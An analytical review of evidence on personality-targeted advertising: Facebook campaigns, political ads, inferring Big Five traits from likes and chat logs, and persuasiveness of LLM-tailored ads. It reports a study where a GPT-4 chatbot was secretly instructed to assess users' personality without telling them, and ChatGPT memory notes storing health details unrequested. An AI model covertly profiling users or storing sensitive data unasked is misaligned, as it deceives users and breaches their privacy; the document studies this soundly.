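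For an advertiser, the 2017 results hold up fairly well, because the delivery software is part of what advertisers pay for. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) advises that companies can keep using such tests to predict which ad will do best on the same platform under the same settings. The psychological claim, that the fit between wording and personality changed what people did, is plausible but not proved. Survey experiments that did assign messages at random found effects in the same direction, but they measured ratings, so they can't be used to work out how much of the 54% was due to fit.

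### When one good message is enough

Most advertisers can find the best single ad and show it to everyone. A comparison of matched and mismatched ads does not test that option, even if it is perfectly randomised. Targeting beats the best single ad only if different people respond best to different messages. The invented figures below show how far two messages, A and B, shift opinion in two groups of equal size.

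| Case | A, group 1 | A, group 2 | B, group 1 | B, group 2 | Best single message | Each group gets its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone responds alike | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Groups differ, but A always wins | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Groups differ, and so does the winner | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

In the second case, group 1 is three times as persuadable as group 2, yet a campaign should still send message A to both. It could save money by contacting only group 1, but it has no reason to write a second message. Tailoring improves results only in the third case. The gain is the average of the two groups' best results (6 and 4, so 5) minus the best average from any single message (4).

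By the same calculation, matched beauty ads in the Facebook campaigns would sell 15.1 items per 100,000 people if introverts and extraverts were equally numerous. Showing everyone the introvert ads would sell 13.6. Matching therefore adds about one sale per 67,000 people, an 11% gain, which is far less than the headline 54%. The rest of the headline gain came from the extravert ads selling poorly to introverts, which an advertiser could have avoided by dropping those ads. Even the 11% is uncertain, because it depends on extraverts having bought 117 times after the extravert ads and 90 times after the introvert ads, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

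For the crossword app, matching produced no gain over showing everyone the same ad. The ad written for people low in openness did at least as well as the other one with both audiences. If everyone had seen it, about 0.75% would have installed the app, against 0.72% with matched ads. As in the table's second case, the two audiences responded differently to the ads, with a statistically significant interaction between ad and audience, but a single ad was still the best choice for both.

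A fair objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knew in advance which ad would win. A company that can't afford a trial run may prefer matching to avoid bad pairings. Bad pairings also caused most of the gap between the charity ads that Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues tested.

### Personality in political advertising

Political messages are a harder test because most voters already have opinions. Brahim Zarouali and colleagues ran two experiments in which software estimated participants' extraversion from their writing. Each person then saw a political ad that either matched or clashed with that estimate. The second experiment used emotionally charged ads. People found the matching ads more persuasive, but the comparison was again with mismatched ads rather than untailored ones.

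For *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) started with 1,552 political ads that had run on Facebook in the UK between December 2019 and December 2021. They gave each ad an openness score, using a language model trained to estimate which readers a text would attract, and picked ten. Two groups of British participants, of 440 and 804 people, rated how persuasive each ad was from 1 to 5, then answered 12 questions that measured their own openness.

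The researchers put each person's and each ad's openness scores on a common scale and measured the distance between them, with zero meaning a perfect match. Each additional standard deviation of distance lowered the rating by 0.07 in the first group and 0.08 in the second. Both effects are small but precisely estimated. The researchers had planned to sort the ads into two categories and later switched to this continuous measure, but they report that the planned analysis gave broadly similar results.

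Simchon and colleagues simulated 100,000 people to show what such an effect could mean, and estimated that closing a typical mismatch between ad and personality would persuade 2,490 more of them. They add that a few thousand votes can decide an election. But the simulation counted people as persuaded if they rated an ad above the midpoint of the scale, which many people would do for a party they already support.

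Existing loyalties also make the matching effect harder to interpret, because real ads differ in subject and party as well as style. People high in openness tend to lean left, so they may favour an ad with a high openness score because they agree with it. To separate agreement from the effect of style, an experiment would have to hold the argument constant and change only the style, which isn't possible with ten existing ads.

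The advantage did appear again in a follow-up from the same line of research, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025). It also used real British political ads matched on openness, but added a pop-up warning when an ad fitted the reader closely enough to suggest targeting. People still found the better-matched ads more persuasive after seeing the warning.

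### How much audiences differ

The broadest evidence for matching is a review of 702 experiments by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, which found an average advantage of about r = .20. Simchon and colleagues quote the same review at 0.17, but the difference matters little in practice. With either figure, someone who has seen a matched message will respond more favourably than someone who hasn't about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if matching had no effect. Averages like this tend to be somewhat too high, because experiments that find an effect are easier to publish.

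The motives, needs and values in this review may also be easier to match than Big Five traits. A message about safety gives someone who values safety a reason to buy, while a lively tone gives an extravert no new reason. Ding and Pan's car rankings are consistent with this explanation.

Comparing .20 with the Facebook results does not show that the laboratory and the field agree. Expressed as a correlation, the link between seeing a matched beauty ad and buying something was about 0.002, although the odds ratio for the same purchases was 1.54. The correlation is so low largely because hardly anyone buys anything after seeing an ad, which leaves very little variation to explain.

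Political scientists have mostly asked whether different audiences respond differently to the same message. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, summarise research finding that persuasive messages move most kinds of people in broadly the same way. The largest source of evidence is a series of 59 experiments by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, published in 2020. The experiments tested 49 advertisements, mostly from the 2016 US presidential race, on 34,000 people. On average, an ad moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intention by 0.7 percentage points. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, and it made little difference whether an ad attacked or promoted a candidate, or who had paid for it.

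Nobody tailored the ads in these experiments to the people watching them, so it goes too far to cite the experiments as a failed test of microtargeting, as researchers including Simchon and colleagues sometimes do. Party loyalty, the most obvious way to divide an American audience, made little difference to how people responded. It would be a little surprising if extraversion mattered more than party in a presidential election, but the experiments can't exclude it because they did not divide the audience by personality.

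Average effects can also hide differences between groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) criticises research on digital campaigns for reporting average effects and neglecting the groups that campaigns target. It cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no effect on average but mobilised particular groups of voters. However, anyone who checks enough groups will find one that seems to respond, so such a pattern needs to be predicted beforehand or confirmed in new data.

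In a 2023 paper, *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Ben Tappin and colleagues compared targeting with the best single message, a comparison missing from the Facebook campaigns. They first tested a set of policy ads on one sample of Americans and used machine learning to work out which ad persuaded which kind of person. They then showed new participants the ad that the model chose for them, the ad that had done best overall, or one picked at random.

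When all the ads concerned the same policy, targeting outperformed the alternatives by an average of 70% or more, though most of that advantage came from one of the two policies tested. The benefit was smaller when the researchers used targeting to choose which policy to discuss with each person. The model used facts such as demographics and politics, so the result is not direct evidence about the Big Five. It shows that audiences sometimes differ enough for tailoring to help, and that researchers can find out where by testing.

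Choosing ads by more than one attribute brought no detectable further gain, so a campaign could have achieved the full measured benefit by knowing only one attribute of each person.

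## How accurately can personality be inferred, and how much does error cost?

Software can estimate people's personality from what they do and write online, but with large errors. Scores inferred from Facebook likes or posts usually correlate at about 0.3 to 0.4 with questionnaire scores. Estimates are somewhat more accurate when a chatbot steers the conversation towards personality, and much less accurate when it just answers requests. At a correlation of 0.30, a campaign that matches messages to inferred scores has only about 30% of the effect it would have with questionnaire scores.

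### Learning from people who took the questionnaire

In the traditional method, which Kogan's company used, researchers fit a statistical model to people who took a questionnaire and shared their data, then apply the model to people who never took the questionnaire. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used this method in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, with 58,466 American volunteers from myPersonality, the app that later supplied data for the 2017 Facebook campaigns.

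The researchers built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 likes, entering 1 if the user had liked the item and 0 if not. Because nearly all the entries were 0, they compressed the table into 100 columns that captured which items the same people tend to like. A regression gave each column a weight, and a user's predicted score was the weighted sum of their values in those columns. The researchers split the users into ten parts and predicted each part with a model fitted to the other nine, so no user's score came from a model fitted to that user's data.

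The predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness and 0.40 for extraversion, and at 0.30 or less for the other three traits. Kosinski and colleagues point out that the openness figure is close to 0.50, the correlation between the openness scores of people who took the questionnaire twice. But the gap is small as much because the questionnaire was short, with only 20 questions for all five traits, as because the model was accurate.

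Likes predicted other facts much better than they predicted personality. The correlation between predicted and actual age was 0.75, and given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time.

Later work using other kinds of data produced similar figures. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, which found that personality predictions from social media had average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. A 2020 meta-analysis by Marengo and Montag found an average correlation of about 0.3, with better results when a model combined several kinds of data with demographics.

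### What "more accurate than a spouse" measured

The best-known claim about trait inference is that a model can judge someone's personality from 300 Facebook likes more accurately than their spouse can. It comes from a 2015 study by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, and Simchon and colleagues repeat it in their paper on political ads. The study used 86,220 volunteers who had answered a 100-item questionnaire and shared their likes. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed 70 likes to beat a roommate and 150 to beat a parent or sibling.

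The study measured accuracy as agreement with the volunteers' own questionnaire answers, which favours the model because the researchers had fitted it to answers of this kind. A wife who correctly said her husband wasn't calm would be marked wrong if he had described himself as calm.

Other people's ratings are also a fairly weak standard of comparison. In a later sample of 68 Facebook users, friends' ratings correlated with users' own answers at only 0.30 on average. Many users had too few likes for the claim to apply to them. The university put the average at about 227, below the threshold for a spouse, and a few heavy users probably inflate that average. In the 2013 sample, the mean was 170 likes but the median was 68.

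### Language models that need no training sample

SCL paid about $800,000 to survey the people whose answers trained its model. With a language model, this step is unnecessary, because a user can give it some text and ask for a personality rating. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 status updates of 1,000 Facebook users, in batches of 20, and asked for a score from 1 to 5 on each trait. The average correlation with questionnaire scores was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. An earlier model that other researchers had trained for this task on Facebook text reached 0.37. Much of the accuracy came from the first 20 posts, and adding more helped less and less.

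In a conversation, unlike in a post, the software can ask questions. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 Americans exchange 15 messages each with a GPT-4 chatbot. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to work out the user's Big Five traits and "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them". The second group's was told to get to know the user, as if meeting for the first time. The third group's was told only "You are a helpful assistant." GPT-4 then scored each user from the transcript, and the users filled in a 60-item questionnaire.

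The table compares these results with the social media figures. In each group, half the users were told to chat naturally and half could use the chatbot however they liked. The last three columns average the two halves, which did not differ significantly.

| Trait | Social media data (Azucar meta-analysis) | Facebook posts, GPT-4 | Chatbot probing for personality | Chatbot getting acquainted | Ordinary assistant |
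|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

With the ordinary assistant, GPT-4 did no better than chance at inferring conscientiousness. The correlation was −0.004 for users who chatted naturally and 0.062 for those who used the chatbot as they liked. For openness, the correlations were 0.195 and 0.018, respectively. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.2.

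*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) also tested a guided conversation and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 with a 50-item questionnaire, similar to those for the probing chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot's and the questionnaire's profiles equally accurate on average (4 out of 5), even though the two methods produced significantly different scores for extraversion and agreeableness. A user's feeling that a profile is right is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate.

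Language models can't always infer personality accurately, even when people talk about themselves at length. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on transcripts of interviews in which American adults described recent emotional and social experiences. The highest correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness with GPT-4.1 Mini. No model got above 0.15 on any other trait, and a version of Meta's Llama had correlations of −0.10 for extraversion and neuroticism. Asking the models to reason step by step did not make them more accurate. A model run three times on the same interviews gave almost the same scores each time, so consistency is not evidence of accuracy.

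Several features of this test would tend to lower its figures. The questionnaire had only two questions per trait, which makes the trait scores noisy and weakens any correlation with them. The researchers also removed capital letters and punctuation before the models read the text. GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even in 2025, and today's best models may well do better with the same transcripts. But no model can infer a trait from text that contains no evidence of it, and a request for help with a spreadsheet may contain very little about whether the user is conscientious.

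### Who gets misjudged

Average correlations can hide errors that affect some groups more than others. From the Facebook posts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated women as more open, conscientious and extraverted than men, although the questionnaires showed no significant gap on those traits. The models also missed the gap in neuroticism that the questionnaires did show. Their errors were larger for men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. However, the correlations were about equally strong within each sex, so the models ranked men among men and women among women about equally well. A campaign that used one cutoff for everyone would label too many women as extraverts, but it could fix this by using a separate cutoff for each sex.

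In the chatbot experiment, GPT-4 scored people too low on every trait, and about 1.5 points too low on neuroticism on a five-point scale. A campaign that took these scores literally would conclude that almost nobody worries much. Ranking people against one another, instead of using the raw scores, avoids this problem. Peters and colleagues also compared accuracy by sex, age, race, education and income. Two of the 25 comparisons were statistically significant, both by income, and chance alone would produce one or two.

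Errors were much more uneven in a study of real chat histories, though it tested demographic facts rather than personality. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers removed messages in which people stated their age, sex, religion or similar facts, then asked a Llama model to guess these facts from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.

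It nevertheless classed half of the women as men and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. Its written explanations relied on stereotypes, such as the idea that technical questions come from men and fluent English from Americans. If a model infers personality in the same way, a woman who writes code could get the profile of a typical male programmer, and collecting more of her messages about code would not correct the error.

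### What the errors cost a campaign

Experiments with AI-written ads have found that, for each standard deviation of a trait, people lean roughly 0.25 standard deviations further towards the message written for that trait. That figure assumes the campaign knows everyone's questionnaire score. If it has only inferred scores that correlate at 0.30 with the questionnaire, people whose inferred extraversion is one standard deviation above the mean average only 0.30 standard deviations above it on the questionnaire, because the rest of the inferred difference is error. The effect therefore falls to 0.25 × 0.30, or about 0.075 standard deviations.

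A campaign with two versions of an ad also has to sort people into two groups. If it splits both the inferred and the questionnaire scores at their medians, and the scores follow a normal distribution, the share of people it sorts correctly is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the two scores and the angle is in radians. Random assignment would sort 50% correctly.

| Source of the scores | Correlation (r) | Usable effect, if the full effect is 0.25 | Share on the correct side of the median |
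|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant chats | 0.12 | 0.03 | 54% |
| Getting-acquainted chats | 0.22 | 0.055 | 57% |
| Facebook posts | 0.30 | 0.075 | 60% |
| Probing chatbot | 0.44 | 0.11 | 65% |
| A better method (hypothetical) | 0.50 | 0.125 | 67% |
| The questionnaire itself | 1.00 | 0.25 | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.30, four people in ten would get the ad meant for the opposite type. Many of them are close to the median, where the mistake matters little. But under the same assumptions, the campaign would also misclassify 38% of people one standard deviation more extraverted than average and 26% of those two standard deviations above average.

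A campaign can reduce these errors by targeting only people with extreme inferred scores. The 10% of people with the highest inferred extraversion would be about 0.53 standard deviations more extraverted than average, which is almost exactly as extraverted as the extravert audience in the 2017 Facebook campaigns. The effect in that group would be about 0.13, but the campaign would have no tailored message for the other 90%.

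Small effects are also harder to detect. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an experiment would need about eleven times as many participants to detect an effect of 0.075 as one of 0.25.

The calculation assumes that the matching effect grows linearly with the trait and that errors in the inferred scores are unrelated to how people respond to the ads. The second assumption may be too pessimistic. Someone who likes a lot of nightclub pages may respond to a party-themed phone ad even if the questionnaire says she is an introvert, so the "error" in her inferred score helps the advertiser. Questionnaires are also noisy, and a model may capture some of what they miss. Correcting for this noise with the reliability of 0.83 that Matz and colleagues report for their extraversion questionnaire would raise the usable effect from 0.075 to about 0.09. But a campaign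 may do worse than the published correlations if its audience differs from the people in the studies.

Most persuasion experiments avoid this loss because they measure personality with a questionnaire, as Matz and colleagues did for the iPhone and Rome ads and Simchon and colleagues did for their political ads. Their effects show what a campaign could achieve if it had everyone's scores, and a campaign that has to infer them should expect much smaller effects. The 2017 Facebook campaigns, however, chose their audiences by likes, so their results already reflect errors in inferring personality and need no further discount.

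### Who holds the data now

Facebook closed Kogan's route to the data when it stopped letting apps collect the likes of users' friends. Social networks still hold their own users' likes and posts. Search engines, browser makers and, more recently, chatbot companies hold comparable records. According to Zaman and Garimella, chatbot companies are introducing sponsored placements and ad targeting based on users' behaviour, which makes conversation histories valuable to advertisers.

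Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages in these histories. For 212 Indian users, they also compared chats with Google and YouTube histories. Searches were better for inferring religion and income, while chats were better for age, education and voting preference. The donors had sent roughly a thousand messages each, compared with 15 in the chatbot experiment, so the correlation of 0.12 for ordinary assistant chats may underestimate what a provider could infer. The size of any underestimate is unclear, since extra Facebook posts added little accuracy after the first few dozen.

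Some chatbots, including ChatGPT, already save short notes about users for later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of ChatGPT's notes from donated histories. For 96% of them, a search for words such as "remember" and "save" found no request to remember anything in the user's message. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information such as health details unless the user asks, but the notes contained health information for 35% of the 65 participants who had any.

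The researchers, using GPT-4o to sort the notes, also found psychological information in 52% of them. This category includes preferences and plans, so the figure doesn't mean that half the notes describe personality. But one example is a note that a user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. A copywriter could do more with that note than with a neuroticism score of 4.2, and getting it didn't require inferring a Big Five trait. The loss calculated above applies only to campaigns that rely on trait scores.

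Chatbot providers also control how the conversation goes. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, changing a few sentences of hidden instructions raised the average correlation from 0.12 to 0.44. Users rated the ordinary assistant as less natural and humanlike than the chatbot that was secretly assessing them.

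## Do messages that language models write for a personality trait persuade better?

People usually rate an AI-written message somewhat higher when it suits their personality, at least for openness and extraversion. For consumer ads, people who score one standard deviation higher on a trait tend to prefer the ad written for that trait more strongly, by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. The effect is much smaller for political ads. Matching also affects ratings more reliably than it affects how much people say they would pay. Most experiments compared matched messages with mismatched ones. When researchers compared tailored ads with generic ones, the tailored ads did better when the product was a weekend in Rome, but not detectably better when it was sneakers.

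### iPhones and sneakers

Matz and colleagues ran seven experiments with 1,788 participants in total, but fewer than 1,500 different people took part because the last experiment brought back 297 from earlier ones. In the first three experiments, participants marked a point between two ads for the same product, one for people high in a trait and one for people low in it. The researchers then calculated how well each person's score on the trait predicted that choice. They left out neuroticism because they expected an ad about emotional stability to appeal to calm and anxious people alike.

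The table shows the standardised coefficients for ratings, including those from two later experiments with a different format. Figures in brackets are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a dash means the researchers did not test the trait.

| Experiment | People | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, choice between two ads | 120 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.40 | (−0.17) |
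| The same test, repeated | 471 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.29 | (0.00) |
| Nike sneakers, choice between two ads | 192 | 0.19 | (0.08) | 0.19 | (0.00) |
| iPhone, ads rated one at a time | 192 | 0.24 | – | 0.35 | – |
| iPhone, one ad per person | 320 | – | – | 0.25 | – |

Openness and extraversion predicted people's preferences in every test. Conscientiousness did so for the iPhone but not for the sneakers, and agreeableness never did. The repeat of the iPhone test is more reliable than the first round because it had four times as many participants. Its coefficients were about 30% lower than the first round's for conscientiousness and extraversion, and less than half as large for openness.

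Matching on moral values gave effects of similar size. ChatGPT wrote five speeches in favour of climate action, each appealing to a different value, and people divided 100 points among them according to how persuasive they were. Those who cared more about fairness, authority or loyalty gave more points to the matching speech (coefficients of 0.25, 0.22 and 0.17), but the researchers found no such effect for care or purity. They also tested exercise messages written for people who focus on gains or on avoiding losses. The coefficient was 0.12, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero in a sample of 192.

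### Higher ratings without higher offers

People easily notice the difference between two opposite ads shown side by side, but real ads arrive one at a time. Matz and colleagues therefore switched to showing 192 people four iPhone ads in turn, asking after each how much they would pay for the phone, up to $1,000. For the ad aimed at extraverts, people offered $33 more for each standard deviation they were higher in extraversion, after adjusting for what they offered in response to the other ads. The corresponding difference for openness was $19, which was not statistically significant.

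Even in this format, people could compare four ads for one phone and adjust their prices accordingly. A later experiment prevented this by showing each of 320 people only one iPhone ad, written for either extraverts or introverts, and one climate speech, based on either fairness or loyalty. The researchers preregistered the experiment, meaning they publicly recorded their plan before collecting data. It is the cleanest test of matching in the series because people were randomly assigned their messages and could not compare two versions.

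Ratings still rose when the message matched the reader, with coefficients of 0.25 for the iPhone ads (matched on extraversion) and 0.23 for the climate speeches (matched on political ideology). The coefficients for how much money people offered were only 0.04 and 0.08, and neither was significant. Extraverts offered more for the iPhone whichever ad they saw, and liberals offered more to the climate politicians whichever speech they read.

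Matching may still affect spending, since the confidence interval for the phone (−0.19 to 0.27) includes an effect as large as the one on ratings. Matz and colleagues suggest that small effects on money need larger samples or repeated exposure. That is reasonable, because how much people offer for a phone depends heavily on their income and whether they need one. But the evidence for tailoring is still mostly ratings, which can predict behaviour poorly. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues ran ads tailored to age and sex on Meta's platforms and found that survey ratings did not reliably predict engagement.

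### A generic ad for comparison

Only the last experiment by Matz and colleagues included generic ads. ChatGPT wrote each of the 297 returning participants an ad for a Rome weekend and another for Nike sneakers, both based on the person's most extreme trait. Everyone also saw a generic ad for each product, in random order. The researchers compared different people's responses to the first ad they saw, and also each person's responses to both ads. The table gives the advantage of the tailored ad, with non-significant results in brackets.

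| Outcome | First ad only | Both ads, same people |
|---|---|---|
| Rome, rating from 1 to 7 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Rome, willingness to pay ($0 to $2,000) | $117 | $58 |
| Sneakers, rating from 1 to 7 | (0.17) | (0.11) |
| Sneakers, willingness to pay ($0 to $150) | ($5) | ($2) |

The $117 estimate, the most striking figure in the paper, is also one of the least certain. Its 95% confidence interval, converted from the standardised coefficient, runs from about $5 to $230. The $58 estimate is more precise because each person serves as their own comparison.

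Matz and colleagues think a trip is easier to tailor than a shoe, because an ad for Rome can feature nightclubs, galleries or aimless walks. They add that people may pay more attention to fit when a purchase is expensive. However, the prompts named the trait for Rome but used adjectives for the sneakers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the product from that of the prompt.

A bigger problem with the Rome result is that no participant saw an ad tailored to somebody else's personality, so the tailored ads may have been better ads regardless of personality. In the paper's published examples, the generic ad has about 70 words and three hashtags, while the tailored ones have roughly 95 to 120 words and more vivid scenes. Many conscientious people might prefer getting lost in "the maze of cobbled streets" to the generic ad's "luxury accommodations". To show that matching the ads to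 personality made the difference, the researchers would have needed a third group who saw ads tailored to other people.

### Twenty significant effects out of 33

Matz and colleagues report in their summary that 30 of 33 effects went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results, so it is not a plausible explanation for the whole pattern. Adding up the effects in the results sections also gives 33, but 21 are significant, one more than the published count. The effects cover very different things and break down as follows.

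| Effects counted | Total | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five traits | 22 | 14 |
| Moral values, political ideology and focus on gains or losses | 11 | 7 |
| All ratings and preferences | 26 | 18 |
| All amounts people said they would pay or donate | 7 | 3 |
| All comparisons with a generic ad | 4 | 2 |

Fourteen of the 22 Big Five effects come from the same small set of iPhone ads, which the researchers used in four experiments. If the extravert ad happened to be unusually good at attracting extraverts, it would have added to the count of successes each time. The researchers also stopped testing agreeableness after it failed three times and concentrated on openness and extraversion, which was a sensible use of their budget but raised the success rate. A company that asked a model for a new ad on a new trait should therefore not expect a 61% chance of a detectable effect.

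### Political ads rewritten for openness

Simchon and colleagues tested whether models could adapt existing political ads to a reader's openness. With real Facebook ads, ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 had fallen by 0.07 or 0.08 points for each standard deviation of difference between the reader's openness and the ad's. For the AI experiments, the researchers gave GPT-3 and ChatGPT a short definition of openness and asked for two versions of each ad, one for people high in the trait and one for people low in it. About 800 British participants then rated each model's ads. Each participant saw ten ads and was randomly assigned one version of each.

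The coefficient was −0.01 for GPT-3, just short of statistical significance, and −0.03 for ChatGPT, which was clearly significant. A reader two standard deviations from a perfect match would therefore rate ChatGPT's ads about 0.06 points lower. The paper's estimate that thousands of people per 100,000 would be swayed comes from the real ads, not from these.

The researchers scored all the rewritten ads with their openness software. The high and low versions differed by only 0.07 standard deviations for GPT-3, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT. From these hundreds of pairs, the researchers showed participants only the ten from each model with the greatest contrast, so the coefficients apply to the models' most strongly tailored ads. A campaign could screen its ads in the same way, but it would have to discard most of them.

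Both versions of a rewritten ad promote the same cause, so readers' politics can explain less of their preference here than with the real ads. The smaller coefficient for ChatGPT may mean that some of the effect for the real ads came from readers agreeing with their content. But the coefficients are hard to compare because the researchers standardised the openness scores separately for each set of ads, and one standard deviation may represent a different amount of tailoring in each.

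*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), describes the matched ads as more persuasive than generic ones, but the experiments did not test generic ads. Participants saw only ads that fitted their personality better or worse.

### Models against human copywriters

For a company deciding whether to use a model, a comparison with its own copywriters' ads may matter more than one with mismatched ads. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared model-written ads with human-written ones. GPT-3.5 wrote one-line phone ads for people high in openness and people high in neuroticism, and the human-written ads for the same traits came from an earlier study. Each of 400 Americans rated one of the four ads from 1 to 5 and later chose a favourite from all four.

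People high in openness rated GPT-3.5's openness ad 4.14 on average, while other people rated it 3.71. People high in neuroticism rated the neuroticism ad lower than others did (3.84 versus 4.00), but the difference was not significant. The human-written ads showed a similar pattern. Among people with the matching trait, the AI and human ads scored about the same, and in the final choice the two AI ads together received 51% of the votes.

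The openness result is weaker evidence for matching than it looks, because it compares two groups of people who saw the same ad, and people who like novelty may be keener on any new phone. The preregistered iPhone experiment avoided this problem by checking whether the difference between extraverts and introverts depended on which ad they saw. Meguellati and colleagues' experiment had no generic ads, although they write that people high in openness responded better to the AI ads than to generic ones. The lack of a significant difference between AI and human ads also doesn't prove that they were equally good, since only about 100 people rated each ad and fewer had the matching trait.

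AI-generated ads did clearly better than human-made ones in a second experiment, where the ads instead used appeals meant for everyone, such as expert endorsement or popularity with other buyers. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 wrote the text, and an image generator supplied the pictures. Of 800 participants, 59.1% preferred the AI ad to the human one. The share was 63.0% for appeals to authority and 62.5% for appeals to popularity, but only 51.5% for ads that stressed a limited offer, which is too close to 50% to count as a difference.

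The experiments don't test whether universal appeals work better than personality tailoring, because they differed in other ways too. The second used much newer models, pictures made for each ad, a different group of participants and a different measure of success. One of the researchers also chose the best ad from the three models' attempts. The 59.1% is good evidence that AI can write an attractive ad, but it doesn't show whether a profile would have made the ad more attractive.

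### When the trait crowds out the product

Results vary partly because asking a model to tailor an ad to a personality can change the product information in the ad. Xu and colleagues studied this in three experiments with 618 people in China, nearly all graduates. GPT-4 wrote pairs of ads in Chinese, one for people high in a trait and one for people low in it. Participants compared the two on persuasiveness, how positive they felt about the topic, and how likely they were to act.

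The first experiment tested messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination, with versions matched to openness and to conscientiousness. Ten psychology students correctly identified the personality each message was for, but only one of the four combinations of topic and trait produced a matching effect. Conscientious people preferred the vaccine message written for them more than other people did, by 0.64 to 0.72 standard deviations. The "timepiece of art" smartwatch ad barely covered the watch's functions, so an artistic reader might have liked the style but still found little reason to buy.

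In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 to mention the same functions in both versions of an ad. The version for people high in openness now described paying at a café "with a flick of the wrist", while the other mentioned a "convenient payment function". Matching effects were 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations for every combination of product and trait except smartwatches and conscientiousness, where the effect was 0.26 and not significant. A third experiment applied the method to five more topics, and the effects were significant on 16 of 18 measures.

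This advice is useful for anyone writing prompts, but the evidence for it is less direct than the paper suggests. The two experiments had different participants, who were not randomly assigned to ads with or without fixed features. The revised prompt also told GPT-4 to avoid "overly flashy language", which may have helped by itself. And the one effect in the first experiment was larger than any in the second. Differences in content can hide a matching effect, but apparently they can also exaggerate one if each group happens to get the arguments it cares about.

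Xu and colleagues blame the drift on how models handle adjectives. Given the word "artistic", a model produces phrases that often accompany it, whether the product is a watch or a vaccine, without first working out what an artistic person would want from that product. Human experts can do this, and the psychologists who wrote the five phone ads in 2012 started from the motives associated with each trait. The explanation is plausible for the 2023 version of GPT-4 in these experiments, but Xu and colleagues did not test human-written messages, and newer models may well plan their arguments better.

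### When everyone prefers the same version

In the experiments in China, nearly everyone also preferred the same personality's version on some topics. People preferred the music festival ad written for extraverts, however extraverted they were themselves, and the donation appeal written for agreeable people. Xu and colleagues use the term "topic stereotypes" for shared expectations such as that a festival should sound lively and a charity should sound warm.

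Tailoring can be pointless even when a matching effect exists, if people with different personalities prefer the same message. In the third experiment, the largest matching effect between the high and low halves of the sample was 0.68 standard deviations, which puts each half about 0.34 from the overall average. The overall preference for the extravert festival ad was at least 0.65, so even the more introverted half must have preferred that ad on average, though less strongly. The last column of the table gives the result of the same calculation for each topic, using the largest matching effect from the relevant experiment.

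| Topic | Version preferred overall | Size of the preference (d) | Likely favourite of the people it was not written for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music festival | High extraversion | 0.65 to 0.74 | The same version |
| Disaster relief donation | High agreeableness | 0.49 to 0.52 | The same version |
| Flu vaccine | High conscientiousness | 0.48 to 0.49 | The same version |
| Flu vaccine | Low openness | 0.41 to 0.43 | The same version |
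| Photography workshop | High openness | 0.31 to 0.35 | Unclear |
| Blind boxes (surprise toys) | Low conscientiousness | 0.18 to 0.20 | Unclear |
| Smartwatch | Low openness | 0.17 to 0.19 | Little preference either way |
| Bottled water | Neither | Below 0.20 | Probably their own version |

An organiser should send everyone the same version of the festival, donation and vaccine ads. Bottled water is the best candidate for two versions, because people have few expectations about how a water ad should sound. These results are averages, and some introverts surely did prefer the quieter festival ad, but a campaign could not reliably identify them from an extraversion score alone.

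### What models change in the text

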